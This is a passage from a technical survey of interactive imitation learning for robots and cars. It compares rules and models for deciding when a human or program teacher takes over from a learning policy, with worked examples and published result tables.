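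When the student is a diffusion policy, its error at removing noise can also signal when the teacher should take over. Such a policy is trained by adding noise to the teacher's actions and teaching a network to remove it. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) adds fresh noise to the student's proposed action many times and measures how badly the network removes it. If the error is higher than for nearly all the training data, usually twice in a row, the teacher takes over and finishes the task.

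In the obstacle example, steering left and steering right both resemble demonstrated actions, so either should give a low error, while an action proposed on unfamiliar gravel should give a high one. The method needs only one policy, and on one task Lee and colleagues cut the time for each round of retraining by a factor of 7.8 compared with an ensemble.

They tested how well each signal predicted failure by letting partly trained robots finish 100 attempts without help. The first number in each cell is the share of failed attempts in which the rule would have called the teacher. The second is the share of successful attempts that it would have left alone:

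| Task | Diff-DAgger | Ensemble variance | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 88% / 77% | 81% / 31% | 95% / 21% |
| Pushing a block, one teacher | 83% / 92% | 100% / 11% | 100% / 2% |
| Pushing a block, two teachers | 100% / 52% | 29% / 90% | 58% / 66% |

The two teachers turned the block in opposite directions, and the ensemble missed 71% of the failures. Lee and colleagues think the conflicting demonstrations made the variance high in the training data, which made the rule insensitive to unfamiliar states. In the steering example, likewise, a threshold high enough to accept the obstacle's variance of 0.154 also accepts the gravel's 0.123.

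The exact rates may be unreliable. Accuracy has to lie between the two rates, but in a fourth task, plugging in a charger, the published accuracies of both older methods fall outside that range. The trained students still differed clearly. From camera images, Diff-DAgger's student plugged in the charger 84% of the time, compared with 49% for cloning, 47% for ThriftyDAgger and 37% for the ensemble. The ensemble-based methods did worse than cloning in several tasks, so badly timed takeovers can be worse than ordinary demonstrations.

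### Predicting failure in vision-language-action models

Many robot policies in 2026 are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They often plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) monitors these models with two signals and raises an alarm if either is too high. One measures how far the network's internal features are from those it produced on its training data. The other measures how much each new plan differs from the part of the previous plan not yet carried out.

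Neither signal needs examples of failure or much extra computation. Seligmann and colleagues scored them on real robots by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 means that some threshold catches every failure without a false alarm. The combined detector scored 1.00 for a model called X-VLA in a kitchen task but only 0.63 for π0.5, a larger model, in a task with cups. Diff-DAgger's signal scored 0.98 and 0.51 in the same two cases, and was too slow to run live in this set-up. These scores depend partly on how often each robot fails, so they are better for comparing detectors on one task than for comparing tasks.

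An alarm also has to come at the right moment. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) went through simulated attempts frame by frame and marked when each robot first went wrong. Many older detectors learn from one label for each whole attempt, so even the good opening moves of a failed attempt are labeled as failure. FailureSpot trains first on rough signals from the robot's planned movements, then on exact labels for a small number of attempts that are hardest for the detector to classify.

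The scores below give the probability that a detector ranks a failing moment above a normal one, on tasks it wasn't trained on. Guessing would score 50%. SAFE learns from the model's internal features and labels for whole attempts, while STAC compares overlapping plans.

| Robot policy | FailureSpot | SAFE | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 90.5% | 76.6% | 64.2% |
| π0-FAST | 85.8% | 81.9% | 83.9% |
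| OpenVLA | 63.0% | 64.7% | – |

The simple versions of FailureSpot and SAFE shown here both perform poorly on OpenVLA, which outputs one movement at a time and so has no overlapping plans to compare. At its most accurate threshold, FailureSpot raised the alarm slightly before the point where failure was marked as starting, on average, which would give a teacher some time to act.

On π0, a detector trained only on the rough movement signals scored 31%, well below guessing. Under these signals, large or inconsistent movements count as evidence of trouble, but π0 often fails by steadily repeating the same unsuccessful grasp. Exact labels were needed to recognise this kind of confident error.

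Both studies measure how well a detector predicts failure, which is not quite the same as predicting when a takeover is needed. Some robots in Ma and colleagues' data went wrong and then recovered without help. Other failures may be impossible for a teacher to fix by the time the alarm sounds. To measure the need directly, an experimenter would have to restart the robot from the moment of the alarm, once with a takeover and once without.

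Even a good detector can interrupt people too often when failures are rare. Suppose the agent is failing in 5% of moments, and a detector flags 80% of those and 10% of the normal ones. About 70% of the flagged moments would be normal. Waiting for several alarms in a row, as Diff-DAgger does, removes some of these interruptions but delays the necessary takeovers.

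## Letting a person decide, and learning from the timing

A person who watches the student can take over whenever something looks wrong, with no threshold to set and no Q-function to train. The person may also notice things that the student can't, such as a ball rolling out from behind a parked van. But people get distracted, wait too long and react differently from one day to the next.

HG-DAgger learns only from what the person does after taking over. Several later methods also learn from when the person takes over, and from the steps at which the person could have taken over but didn't.

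### HG-DAgger

Kelly and colleagues designed HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, so that the person has uninterrupted control during corrections. It works like this:

1. The person records some ordinary driving, and the student trains on it.
2. The student drives while the person watches. If the car gets into a situation that the person considers unsafe, the person takes the wheel, drives back to safety and then returns control.
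3. The person's actions during takeovers join the dataset. The method discards everything the student did.
4. The student retrains on the whole dataset and drives again.

The student is an ensemble of networks, so the computer can measure its doubt by combining the variances of the networks' outputs. Variances of 0.03 in steering and 0.04 in speed give a doubt of √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The computer records the student's doubt at the start of each takeover. After training, it averages the last quarter of these records to get a safety threshold τ. The earlier records come from much cruder students, so they are less informative about the finished one.

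In EnsembleDAgger, the engineer picks such a threshold by hand. In HG-DAgger, the person decides on every takeover during training, and τ plays no part. The threshold only marks the states where the trained student is likely to be safe.

In 2019, Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave between. Every student started from 10,000 steps of human driving and then trained for five more rounds, most of which added 2,000 steps. In simulation, the student trained with HG-DAgger improved faster and more steadily than those trained with DAgger or behavioral cloning. The DAgger student became erratic in the later rounds, when the human's steering had less effect on the car. Kelly and colleagues suspect that this reduced control made the human's labels worse.

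They also tested the threshold by starting the finished student close to obstacles. It hit something about once every 1.6 km when it started from states with doubt below τ, compared with about once every 130 metres from states with doubt above τ.

On a real car with simulated obstacles, HG-DAgger's student had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger's student had one collision and left the road once, while the student trained by cloning had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that these drives were too few to support firm conclusions. Later results were less favorable to HG-DAgger, which barely beat cloning in AdapMen's test with a human teacher.

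The threshold also depends on the person's habits. If doubt rises as the car drifts into trouble, someone who reacts late will take over at a higher level of doubt than someone who reacts promptly, and τ will be too high.

### Treating the absence of a takeover as approval

An HG-DAgger student may learn to get off the gravel without learning to stay off it. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a small counterexample. The student turns left or right at a junction. Turning left leads to a bad state, where the person always takes over and shows how to recover. HG-DAgger stores only the recovery, so a student that always turns left and then copies the recovery perfectly has no training error. In practice, HG-DAgger starts with ordinary demonstrations, which might show the right turn, but the takeovers add no data that discourages turning left.

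Their own method, EIL, gives every action in every state a cost score C(s, a), and the student picks the action with the lowest score. The score is a kind of value function, but unlike a Q-value it doesn't predict future reward. It only has to satisfy three kinds of constraint:

| Part of the drive | Interpretation | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Student drives, no takeover follows soon | Good enough | C(s, a) ≤ B |
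| Last steps before a takeover | Bad | C(s, a) > B |
| Person drives | Person's action is the best one | C(s, a_T) < C(s, a′) for every other action a′ |

B is an arbitrary dividing line, which Spencer and colleagues set to 0. The engineer chooses how many steps before a takeover count as bad, and can also mark the first steps of the takeover as bad, because the car is still in trouble then.

Training penalises each violated constraint by the size of the violation. For instance, if an approved step has a score of 0.4, the penalty is 0.4. As published, the penalties can all be avoided by giving every action a score of exactly B, which leaves the student with no preference between actions. Requiring the scores to differ by a small margin, as is usual with this kind of penalty, would prevent this.

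The theory extends DAgger's. After enough rounds, at least one of the students, when it drives by itself, violates the constraints only slightly more than the best fixed score function would have over all the rounds. This guarantee also holds without the third constraint, so a student could learn from someone who has only an emergency-stop button.

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short manoeuvres. They marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad, because the car planned 15 steps ahead. These are the results for a right turn with a human teacher:

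| | Person's steps until collision-free | All steps until collision-free | Jerkiness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Behaviour cloning | Over 1,680 | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| Person driving | – | – | 0.0114 |

HG-DAgger needed less data to stop crashing, but its student weaved, probably because most of its data came from sudden recoveries. EIL's student drove more smoothly because it also learned from the calm stretches when the person did not intervene. In simulation, where a program replaced the person, EIL learned faster than HG-DAgger.

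Spencer and colleagues also used the simulation to vary how much error the program tolerated before taking over. A program that took over at the slightest error trained a worse student than a program that tolerated moderate errors, because the student saw too few of its own mistakes. A program that tolerated very large errors also did badly, because it hardly ever corrected anything.

### Modelling the decision to take over

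EIL sorts steps into good and bad. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) instead estimates how likely a takeover was at each step. In its example, a robot arm moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. A person who expects the robot to hit the jar will probably take over if the jar is glass, but may not bother if it is plastic.

Let a_H be the action that the person would take and â the action that they expect from the student. The model is

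P(takeover) = Φ( Q(s, a_H) − E[Q(s, â)] − c )

where c is the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve, so the probability is one half when the expression in brackets is zero and approaches 1 as it grows. This resembles the value-gap rule with a soft threshold. However, it uses the person's guess about the student's next action, because a person usually can't see that action before the robot carries it out.

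The Q-values are unknown, so Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that a person chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^Q. The difference between two Q-values is then the logarithm of the ratio of the two actions' probabilities. Suppose c is 3 and a driver would steer left with probability 0.6, go straight with probability 0.3 and steer right with probability 0.005. If the driver would steer left now but expects the student to go straight, the gap is ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.7, and the chance of a takeover is about 1%. If the driver expects the student to steer right, the gap is 4.8 and the chance is about 96%. The full model averages over all the actions that the driver might take.

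MILE trains two networks. One is the student's policy, which also serves as a model of the person's policy, and the other predicts what the person expects the student to do. They are trained together to predict whether the person takes over at each step, and the policy is also trained to predict the person's actions during takeovers. A step without a takeover suggests that the action the person expected from the student was nearly as good as the person's own, so training tends to make that expected action more probable. The policy can therefore learn from every step, including the many where the person didn't take over.

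The assumption about probabilities has a drawback. If a driver always passes obstacles on the left, passing on the right gets a tiny probability, and the model assigns it a very low value even though the driver might not mind it at all.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on a moon-landing game and three simulated robot-arm tasks. After 15 attempts, it did best on two of the four tasks and tied for best on the others. But the simulated people took over according to MILE's own formula, which gave it an advantage over methods that make other assumptions.

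The tests with real people are more convincing. A robot arm had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole, and one person supervised three attempts per round. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds, while HG-DAgger and two similar methods hardly improved. In a study with ten other people, who had control 30–40% of the time, the model predicted takeovers better than an ordinary classifier. The participants had first watched the robot make three attempts. The model assumes that people's expectations of the robot are accurate, so it would probably do worse with someone who had never seen the robot move.

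### Learning to avoid takeovers

RLIF, a 2023 method by Luo and colleagues, takes one point off for each takeover and doesn't require the student to copy the person.

If a safety driver always brakes hard just before a collision, an HG-DAgger student learns to do the same. In RLIF, the penalty for a takeover also lowers the Q-values of the earlier actions that led to it. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 1, an action that causes a takeover ten steps later has its Q-value lowered by about 0.9. The student can therefore learn to slow down early, which the driver never demonstrated. It can become better than the driver because it only has to satisfy the driver's judgement of when to take over.

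This depends on takeovers coming after bad actions. Luo and colleagues compared their simulated teacher, which relies on a separate judge's Q-values, with one that took over at random. These are the scores for the walking robot, where 100 is the level of a reference expert:

| Teacher's own level | RLIF, value-based takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
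| About 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 |
| About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |

When takeovers were random, the student ended up about as good as its teacher. This is probably because every step the student controls has the same chance of a penalty, whatever the student does, while steps inside a takeover have none. The teacher's actions therefore look better than the student's own, even when they are worse, and RLIF becomes an indirect way of copying the teacher.

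With value-based takeovers, the teacher's own skill hardly mattered. But with worse and worse judges, the score of the weakest teacher's student fell from 103 to 67 to 34.

All the students also began with ten recordings of an expert walking, so they had seen better actions than the weak teachers could show them. But cloning those recordings scored only 44, so the takeovers still contributed a great deal. HG-DAgger scored low partly because it had too few corrections, since it reached 113 with the best teacher when random takeovers covered 85% of the steps.

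Luo and colleagues also prove that RLIF's student can't fall far below the better of two policies, the one the teacher drives with and the one behind the judge's Q-values. The proof assumes that the teacher's own driving would pass the judge's test in every state. If the test allows a value gap of δ, such a teacher's return can be at most δ/(1−γ) below the judge's. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is one point out of a possible 100. The proof therefore doesn't cover poor drivers with good judgement, and the case for learning from them comes from the experiments.

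RLIF also worked with a real person. After about 20 minutes of training by one operator, a robot arm inserted a peg with a clearance of 1.5 millimetres in all 20 test attempts. The arm also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success. How people time their takeovers may help explain why RLIF did so much worse in the user study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, although the tasks and time limits also differed.

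### When people actually take over

MILE and the simulated teachers in RLIF are both built on the assumption that people react to the current step. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked this with the eight people whose corrections they had scored. They used the Q-values of a policy that had mastered the task to compare the robot's actions just before takeovers with its actions at other times, and found almost no difference. The robot's recent progress did differ. People tended to take over after the value of the robot's situation had stopped rising or begun to fall.

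Their model of a person therefore compares the value of the current state with its value k steps earlier. A takeover becomes likely when

V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ

where δ is a threshold fitted to the recorded takeovers. The best fit had k = 9 and δ = −0.158. If success is worth 1 and γ is 0.99, the value falls by about that much when a robot goes from 22 steps away from success to 44. Although Teegavarapu and colleagues describe people as reacting to stalled progress, the fitted model reacts to a robot that has clearly lost ground.

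The model caught 61% of the takeovers held back for testing, and 17.5% of its alarms were right. A model based on single bad actions caught 45%, and 11% of its alarms were right. Even the better model's alarms were usually wrong, so it is still hard to predict when a person will take over.

The choice of model still matters, because most researchers develop their methods with simulated people. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods by how well they did with real teachers, and only the progress model reproduced that ranking. The model based on single bad actions made HG-DAgger look better than it was. The ranking with real teachers came from only four people and two tasks.

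Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, also study what can be learned from when a person steps in. In their experiments, people pushed a robot arm off its planned path. The timing and first direction of a push together helped predict where the person wanted the arm to go. Once the person had let go of the arm, the timing added little to what its final position already showed.

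### From a penalty to a bonus

Teegavarapu and colleagues built Q-OIL on these findings. It replaces RLIF's penalty with the task reward and a small bonus for the person's actions. Under RLIF, the student could avoid all penalties by standing still, as long as the person never lost patience and took over, but under Q-OIL it earns nothing for standing still.

A bonus creates a different temptation. Suppose each step of a takeover earns 0.1 extra, a takeover lasts ten steps, and γ is 0.99. An ordinary Q-function would add these up and value the start of the takeover at an extra 0.96, almost as much as completing the task, which is worth 1. The student would learn to get into trouble, which is why Q-OIL has two Q-functions. The one that guides the student has the target

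r + bonus + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

where Q_task is the other one, which learns from the task reward alone. Each of the person's actions then gains only its own 0.1, and the steps before the takeover gain nothing. The student also copies the person's corrections slightly. In simulation, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with a single Q-function failed when the bonus was large.

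The person's skill still matters. With simulated teachers that never failed, HG-DAgger was competitive with Q-OIL, but Q-OIL's lead was largest when the teachers were weakest. In a test where a real two-armed robot poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker, Q-OIL's student succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the method that combines copying with ordinary reinforcement learning. The person had control for 11% of the training steps with Q-OIL and 24% with the other method.

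### Late takeovers

Suppose a car turns into the wrong lane, and the person takes over five seconds later, just before an oncoming lorry arrives. HG-DAgger stores the emergency swerve but nothing about the turn. If EIL marks the last two seconds before the takeover as bad, it treats the turn as good enough. Marking the last ten seconds would include the turn, but also five seconds of good driving before it. RLIF does better because its penalty carries back to the turn, though it may need many similar drives to identify which step caused the problem.

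Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, found that students trained with late takeovers performed worse than those trained with prompt ones, mainly because late takeovers showed them less about how to avoid errors. Their method, LfDI, assumes that a person takes over when the errors in a recent stretch of driving add up to more than a tolerance α. This tolerance is higher for a distracted person than for an attentive one. After each takeover, the person gives a rough estimate of how late it was, which LfDI uses to estimate α.

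These estimates let LfDI compare some stretches of driving. If one stretch led to a takeover at α = 5 and another passed without one at α = 3, the first must contain more error. If the first led to a takeover at α = 3 and the second passed at α = 5, either could be worse, so LfDI does not rank them. From many pairs it can rank, it learns a cost for each action. The student then trains to copy the person during takeovers and to keep the cost of its own actions low everywhere else.

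In simulated driving and on a simulated humanoid robot, LfDI reduced crashes without making the students worse at their tasks. LfDI needs a teacher who can judge how late they stepped in, which is easier after a near miss than after a slow drift. People supervising the simulated cars delayed without being told to. Some didn't react in time, some waited to see whether the car would recover, and some took over too late to prevent a crash.

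A simpler correction is to treat the takeover as if it had started earlier. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, for a cruise control that adjusts its speed to bends and speed limits. If the driver presses the accelerator between the 100-metre and 140-metre marks, the system extends this section backwards by half its length, so that it begins at 80 metres. It never extends the section by more than three seconds of driving. Since drivers also tend to overreact, the system then averages the driver's speed with its own. If it was doing 80 km/h and the driver wanted 90, it does about 85 on the next trip.

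Forty-three people drove the same simulated country road several times, first with the ordinary cruise control and then with the one that learned:

| | Ordinary | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time with any intervention | 55% | 23% |
| Share of time using the pedals | 22% | 12% |
| General satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speed, out of 5 | 3.06 | 4.14 |

Everyone drove with the ordinary system first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The study also didn't test a version that learned without the two corrections, stretching and averaging, so it can't show how much they helped. It does show that a system can learn something useful from ordinary drivers' imprecise interventions.

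### Inconsistent people and misplaced trust

The driver study also involved takeovers that had nothing to do with mistakes. In an earlier study by the same group, drivers on real roads most often intervened because they wanted a different speed, even though the system was working as designed. They also intervened consistently in a few bends but not in similar ones elsewhere. A method that treats every takeover as a sign of danger would draw the wrong conclusion about the bends where drivers intervened, and one that treats the absence of a takeover as approval would then contradict that conclusion in the similar bends.

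Some interventions were accidents, but the cruise control learned from every press of a pedal. The affected drivers found it difficult and irritating to undo what it had learned. Schwager and colleagues recommend sorting interventions by cause and learning only from those that a driver repeats over several trips. This would filter out most accidents, but the system would also take longer to learn from a real correction.

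Even a careful teacher can be inconsistent. Spencer and colleagues tested this in a racing game, where a neural network decided when to take over but often gave very different scores to similar situations. EIL and HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger at first, but then both stopped improving. More data doesn't help when similar states count as good on one lap and bad on the next.

The first moments of a takeover can also be unreliable, especially with complicated robots. Partly for this reason, *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, treats human corrections as data of mixed quality. It cites earlier work in which the robot's hand jumped at the moment of takeover because of a mismatch between the operator and the robot.

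The timing of takeovers can also shift gradually as the person comes to trust the student. Zhu and colleagues expect people to wait longer as the student improves, because they have seen it recover before. The same drift towards the verge might then trigger a takeover in the first week but not in the fourth, and EIL would have to label it both bad and good enough. In RLIF, each takeover penalises the student, so penalties fall whether the student is making fewer mistakes or the person has stopped paying attention. HG-DAgger's threshold would also be less reliable, because it comes from the last quarter of the takeovers, when trust is likely to be highest.

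But people don't always become more patient as a robot improves. In an earlier study that Wang and colleagues describe, people stepped in sooner when the robot seemed more competent, and some of their corrections were unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues built growing patience into their simulated teachers, so their results don't show how common it is among real teachers. An engineer could test whether a real teacher becomes more patient by replaying the same recorded mistakes at the start and end of training and comparing when the teacher takes over.

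Automatic rules can have all these problems too if they learn from human takeovers. Cai and colleagues train a rule that triggers a request for help when a person would have stepped in. The person no longer has to watch, but the rule can reproduce that person's delays and misplaced trust.

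## How much access to the teacher a rule needs

Whether an engineer can use a rule often depends on what information it needs about the teacher. A person can't state a Q-value, and naming a steering angle ten times a second is about as much work as driving the car. The value-gap rule needs the most information. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) needs nothing from the teacher before a takeover, because a separate model estimates the robot's progress from video. AIM (adaptive intervention mechanism), by Cai and colleagues, falls between the two. It trains a network on the teacher's corrections to predict when the student needs help.

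| Needed before a takeover starts | Rules | Can a person supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's Q-values | Importance advising, TS2C, AdapMen | Only through estimates, such as the ones TS2C learns from the teacher's driving |
| Teacher's action probabilities | EGPO, AdapMen's substitute rule | Only through a model fitted to many of the person's actions |
| Teacher's action at every step | Action-difference rule, EnsembleDAgger | Yes, but it is about as much work as driving |
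| Record of the teacher's past actions or takeovers | SafeDAgger's classifier, AIM, MILE's model of takeovers | Yes |
| Nothing beyond the demonstrations | ThriftyDAgger, RND-DAgger, Diff-DAgger, Reward-DAgger | Not needed |

Human-gated methods aren't in the table because the person applies the rule. The table also covers only the start of a takeover, since any rule can use the teacher's actions without extra queries once the teacher is in control. Access is mostly a problem with human teachers. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning can give its action probabilities in any state, and often Q-values too.

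### AdapMen without Q-values

In 2023, Liu and colleagues wanted AdapMen to work with teachers whose Q-values are unknown, so they replaced the value gap with an upper limit on it. Suppose m steps remain, including the current one, and each is worth at most 1. If the student chooses the action that the teacher would have chosen, it loses nothing. If it chooses a different one, it can lose at most m. The value gap in state s is therefore at most

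m · D(s)

where D(s) is the total variation distance between the two policies. To calculate it, take the difference between the two policies' probabilities for each action, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the total. The result is 0 if the policies are identical and 1 if they never choose the same action. The published theorem uses m − 1 instead of m, which would make the last step of every drive risk-free, but the proof supports m.

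The teacher takes over when m · D(s) exceeds AdapMen's threshold p. The true gap is never larger than m · D(s), so every step the student keeps has a gap of at most p, and AdapMen's guarantee still holds. However, the teacher takes over more often than it needs to, which gives the student more corrections to learn. With p = 1 and 100 steps remaining, the student keeps control only if D(s) is at most 1%. If each policy always presses the same button in a given state, D(s) is either 0 or 1, so any disagreement before the final step triggers a takeover.

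Steering causes a further problem, because D(s) is 1 for any two policies that each give a single, slightly different angle. For continuous actions, Liu and colleagues therefore use policies that give a spread of actions, and they replace D(s) with the square root of another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never smaller than D(s). If the student's and the teacher's steering follow bell curves centred on a_S and a_T, both with standard deviation σ, the teacher takes over when

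|a_S − a_T| > √2 · σp / m.

This is another action-difference rule. Its limit is tighter where the steering varies less, and it loosens towards the end of the drive, when there is less reward left to lose.

The substitute therefore has the same trouble as the old rule in telling harmless differences from fatal ones. In the earlier example, the student's steering differed from the teacher's by 0.08 on the empty road and by 0.04 beside the drop. With 50 steps remaining and σ = 0.05 in both places, the substitute estimates a loss of 57 on the road and 28 beside the drop, while the true losses are 0 and about 50. It estimates a larger loss beside the drop only if the steering is more precise there. With σ = 0.01 beside the drop, the estimate rises to 141, which is nearly three times the remaining reward but does trigger the takeover.

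Even so, in the MetaDrive simulator the substitute performed about as well as the teacher's own Q-values, while the Q-values estimated from five drives did clearly worse. Exact probabilities therefore seem to have been more useful there than approximate values. But the comparison used only a strong teacher, and Xue and colleagues found that action-based rules hold students back when the teacher is weak.

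### How AIM learns when to ask

AIM needs the teacher's full attention only at the start. It works like this:

1. The teacher watches the student for two drives and takes over when necessary. AIM stores the teacher's steps and the student's steps separately.
2. A network called the proxy Q-function learns to score actions. In each state where the teacher drove, the target score for the teacher's action is −1. The current student also proposes an action there, and if its squared difference from the teacher's exceeds a limit ε, the target for the student's action is +1.
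3. The network also learns from pairs of consecutive steps in both stores. The target for each step is γ times the highest score that any action gets in the next state.
4. From the third drive on, the student drives without supervision. It asks for help when the score of its intended action is above the 95th percentile of the scores that its current actions get in the states from its own store.
5. The teacher then drives until the squared difference between the two actions is at most ε. AIM sets ε to the average squared difference over the teacher's store.
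6. The student trains to copy the teacher's stored actions. AIM then retrains the network and recalculates the percentile.

The scores are only a proxy for Q-values because they don't predict reward. A high score means the student probably needs help. If the teacher would steer around some traffic cones and the student would drive into them, the student's action gets a target of +1. Step 3, temporal-difference propagation, passes this high score back to earlier time steps, much as RLIF passes back its penalty, so the student can ask for help before it reaches the cones.

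Taking the highest score in the next state means assuming the worst action there. A student that has learned to steer around the cones might therefore still get a high score as it approaches them, because it could still drive into them.

Step 2 also reintroduces the action-difference rule. Although AIM also looks ahead, it predicts whether the student's and teacher's actions would differ, much as SafeDAgger's classifier does. It therefore also treats a safe overtake as a mistake if the teacher would have stayed behind the slow car.

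### How well AIM performed

Cai and colleagues tested AIM on driving in MetaDrive, with 50 maps for training and 50 new ones for testing, and on MiniGrid, a grid world in which the student opens a series of doors to reach a goal. Each method was limited to about 2,000 steps of the teacher's time. For the human-gated methods, HG-DAgger and PVP (proxy value propagation, which learns values from takeovers similarly to AIM), every step counted because the teacher had to watch. For the automatic rules, only steps when the teacher was in control counted.

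| Method | MetaDrive: teacher's steps / all steps | MetaDrive: success | MiniGrid: teacher's steps / all steps | MiniGrid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | – | 0.84 | – | 0.78 |
| Behaviour cloning | 2,000 / 2,000 | 0.33 | 2,000 / 2,000 | 0.01 |
| HG-DAgger | 900 / 2,000 | 0.61 | 200 / 2,000 | 0.20 |
| PVP | 400 / 2,000 | 0.62 | 200 / 2,000 | 0.34 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 / 3,600 | 0.60 | 2,000 / 5,600 | 0.38 |
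| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 / 9,500 | 0.58 | 2,000 / 7,400 | 0.42 |
| AIM | 1,900 / 7,700 | 0.82 | 400 / 4,400 | 0.63 |

AIM's student drove almost as well as its teacher. ThriftyDAgger is the fairest comparison. Its student received slightly more help than AIM's in MetaDrive and five times as much in MiniGrid, yet it still did worse. AIM's lead over the human-gated methods depends on counting a step the teacher spends watching the same as a step it spends driving. Counted that way, AIM's student got more than five times as much driving practice in MetaDrive as HG-DAgger's, and twice as many corrections.

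Looking ahead accounts for much of AIM's success in MetaDrive. Without temporal-difference propagation, its success rate fell from 0.82 to 0.57, about the same as ThriftyDAgger's. The rate fell from 0.82 to 0.61 when Cai and colleagues used +1 and −1 as rewards at each takeover instead of as direct targets for the scores.

The corrections themselves also seem to have been useful. Cai and colleagues discarded those from the first two drives and trained new students from scratch on the rest. These students did about as well as students trained the same way on PVP's corrections, although PVP's teacher had watched every step.

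However, every teacher in these experiments was a neural network, including those that stood in for a watching human. In the first two drives, the network took over whenever the squared difference exceeded ε, which is also how AIM labels the student's actions. The results therefore show that AIM can predict a formula from a few examples. A person who reacts late or tolerates harmless differences would be harder to predict. Cai and colleagues also assume that the teacher always acts correctly.

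### Do AIM's requests fade?

AIM's threshold is a percentile of the scores given to the student's actions, so about 5% of its actions in the stored states count as reasons to ask for help, however good the student becomes. The scores should fall towards −1 as more of the student's actions match the teacher's, but the threshold falls too. If every score drops by the same amount, the same actions stay above the threshold. Cai and colleagues nevertheless present AIM as a method whose requests become rarer as the student improves.

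If new drives resemble the stored ones, the student drives for about 19 steps between requests. With takeovers of six steps on average, the teacher would drive 6 of every 25 steps, or 24%. AIM's overall intervention rate in MetaDrive is also 24%, though the exact match is probably a coincidence.

Requests can still fade if the student stops visiting the states that get high scores. The store includes states from early, clumsy drives, and a better student may rarely return to them. This probably explains why the student stopped asking for help on a simple test road with traffic cones and one roadblock. After 2,000 training steps, it asked only near the cones and the roadblock. After 3,000, it no longer asked at the roadblock, and after 4,000 it didn't ask at all. ThriftyDAgger's student was still asking in both places.

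An opposite effect makes further requests more likely. When the student asks for help, the teacher's action goes into the teacher's store, so the student's own store fills mainly with low-scoring steps, which lowers the percentile. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how varied the roads are. On the varied MetaDrive maps, AIM asked for less help than ThriftyDAgger during the first 4,000 steps, but its intervention rate over the whole run was higher, at 24% compared with 21%.

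With a fixed threshold, such as a score of 0, requests would stop once all the scores were close to −1. TimelyDAgger instead adjusts its threshold after every takeover. It compares the teacher's first few actions with those the student would have taken. If the actions all agree, the takeover was probably too early, and the threshold rises. If the teacher first has to undo the robot's last movement, the takeover was probably too late, and the threshold falls. A student that keeps asking unnecessarily therefore asks less and less often. Zhao and colleagues tested this adjustment in two simulated tasks, and in both it trained a better student than a fixed threshold did.

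### Watching the task instead of the teacher

Reward-DAgger uses the robot's progress on its task, rather than what the teacher would do, to decide when the robot needs help. A model trained on videos of many robot tasks estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the current task the robot has completed. The robot asks for help if this estimate drops sharply over the last 75 frames, as when the robot lets go of a cup, or shows no upward trend over the last 225 frames, as when the robot keeps missing a grasp. The rule also needs no access to the student's internal calculations, so it doesn't have to be recalibrated each time the student retrains.

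Li and colleagues chose one group of settings on four simulated tasks and used it unchanged on real robots. The students' average success rate on four real tasks started at 49%. After two rounds of training, it reached 64% with Reward-DAgger, 55% with Diff-DAgger and 53% with ThriftyDAgger. Each single-task rate comes from only 20 attempts, and the progress model had trained on the same or closely related examples for three of the four tasks. Reward-DAgger also did best on the fourth task, which was new to the model.

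The drawback is that help comes only after something has gone wrong. A robot that drops a cup can usually pick it up again. But a car heading for the edge of a mountain road keeps making progress until it leaves the road, so a progress model would trigger help too late. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to high-risk settings and suggest adding a model that predicts what will happen next.

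### An assistant in place of the person

Another way to save a person's time is to build a program that can do most of the teaching. *Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes one from a single human demonstration. The program, called the assistant, finds the object in the current camera image, works out how it has moved since the demonstration and shifts the recorded movements to match, so it can repeat the task with the object in a new position.

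The assistant first records nine more demonstrations, and the student trains on all ten. Then the student and the assistant share control for four rounds of five attempts each. Every eight actions, a random draw decides which of them acts next. The assistant's chance of being picked is 70% in the first round and falls to 24% by the fourth. The assistant always has control near the object, where precision matters most. A person watches throughout and takes over when the robot is about to fail.

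This is essentially DAgger's random rule with a protected zone around the object. In tests on two simulated tasks, removing the zone made the trained student worse and required much more human help, presumably because a student early in training mostly knocks the object over when it gets close. This happened even though the zone should leave the student open to the same growing errors as cloning, since it never practises the most delicate part of the task during training and sees only the states that the assistant or the person reaches there.

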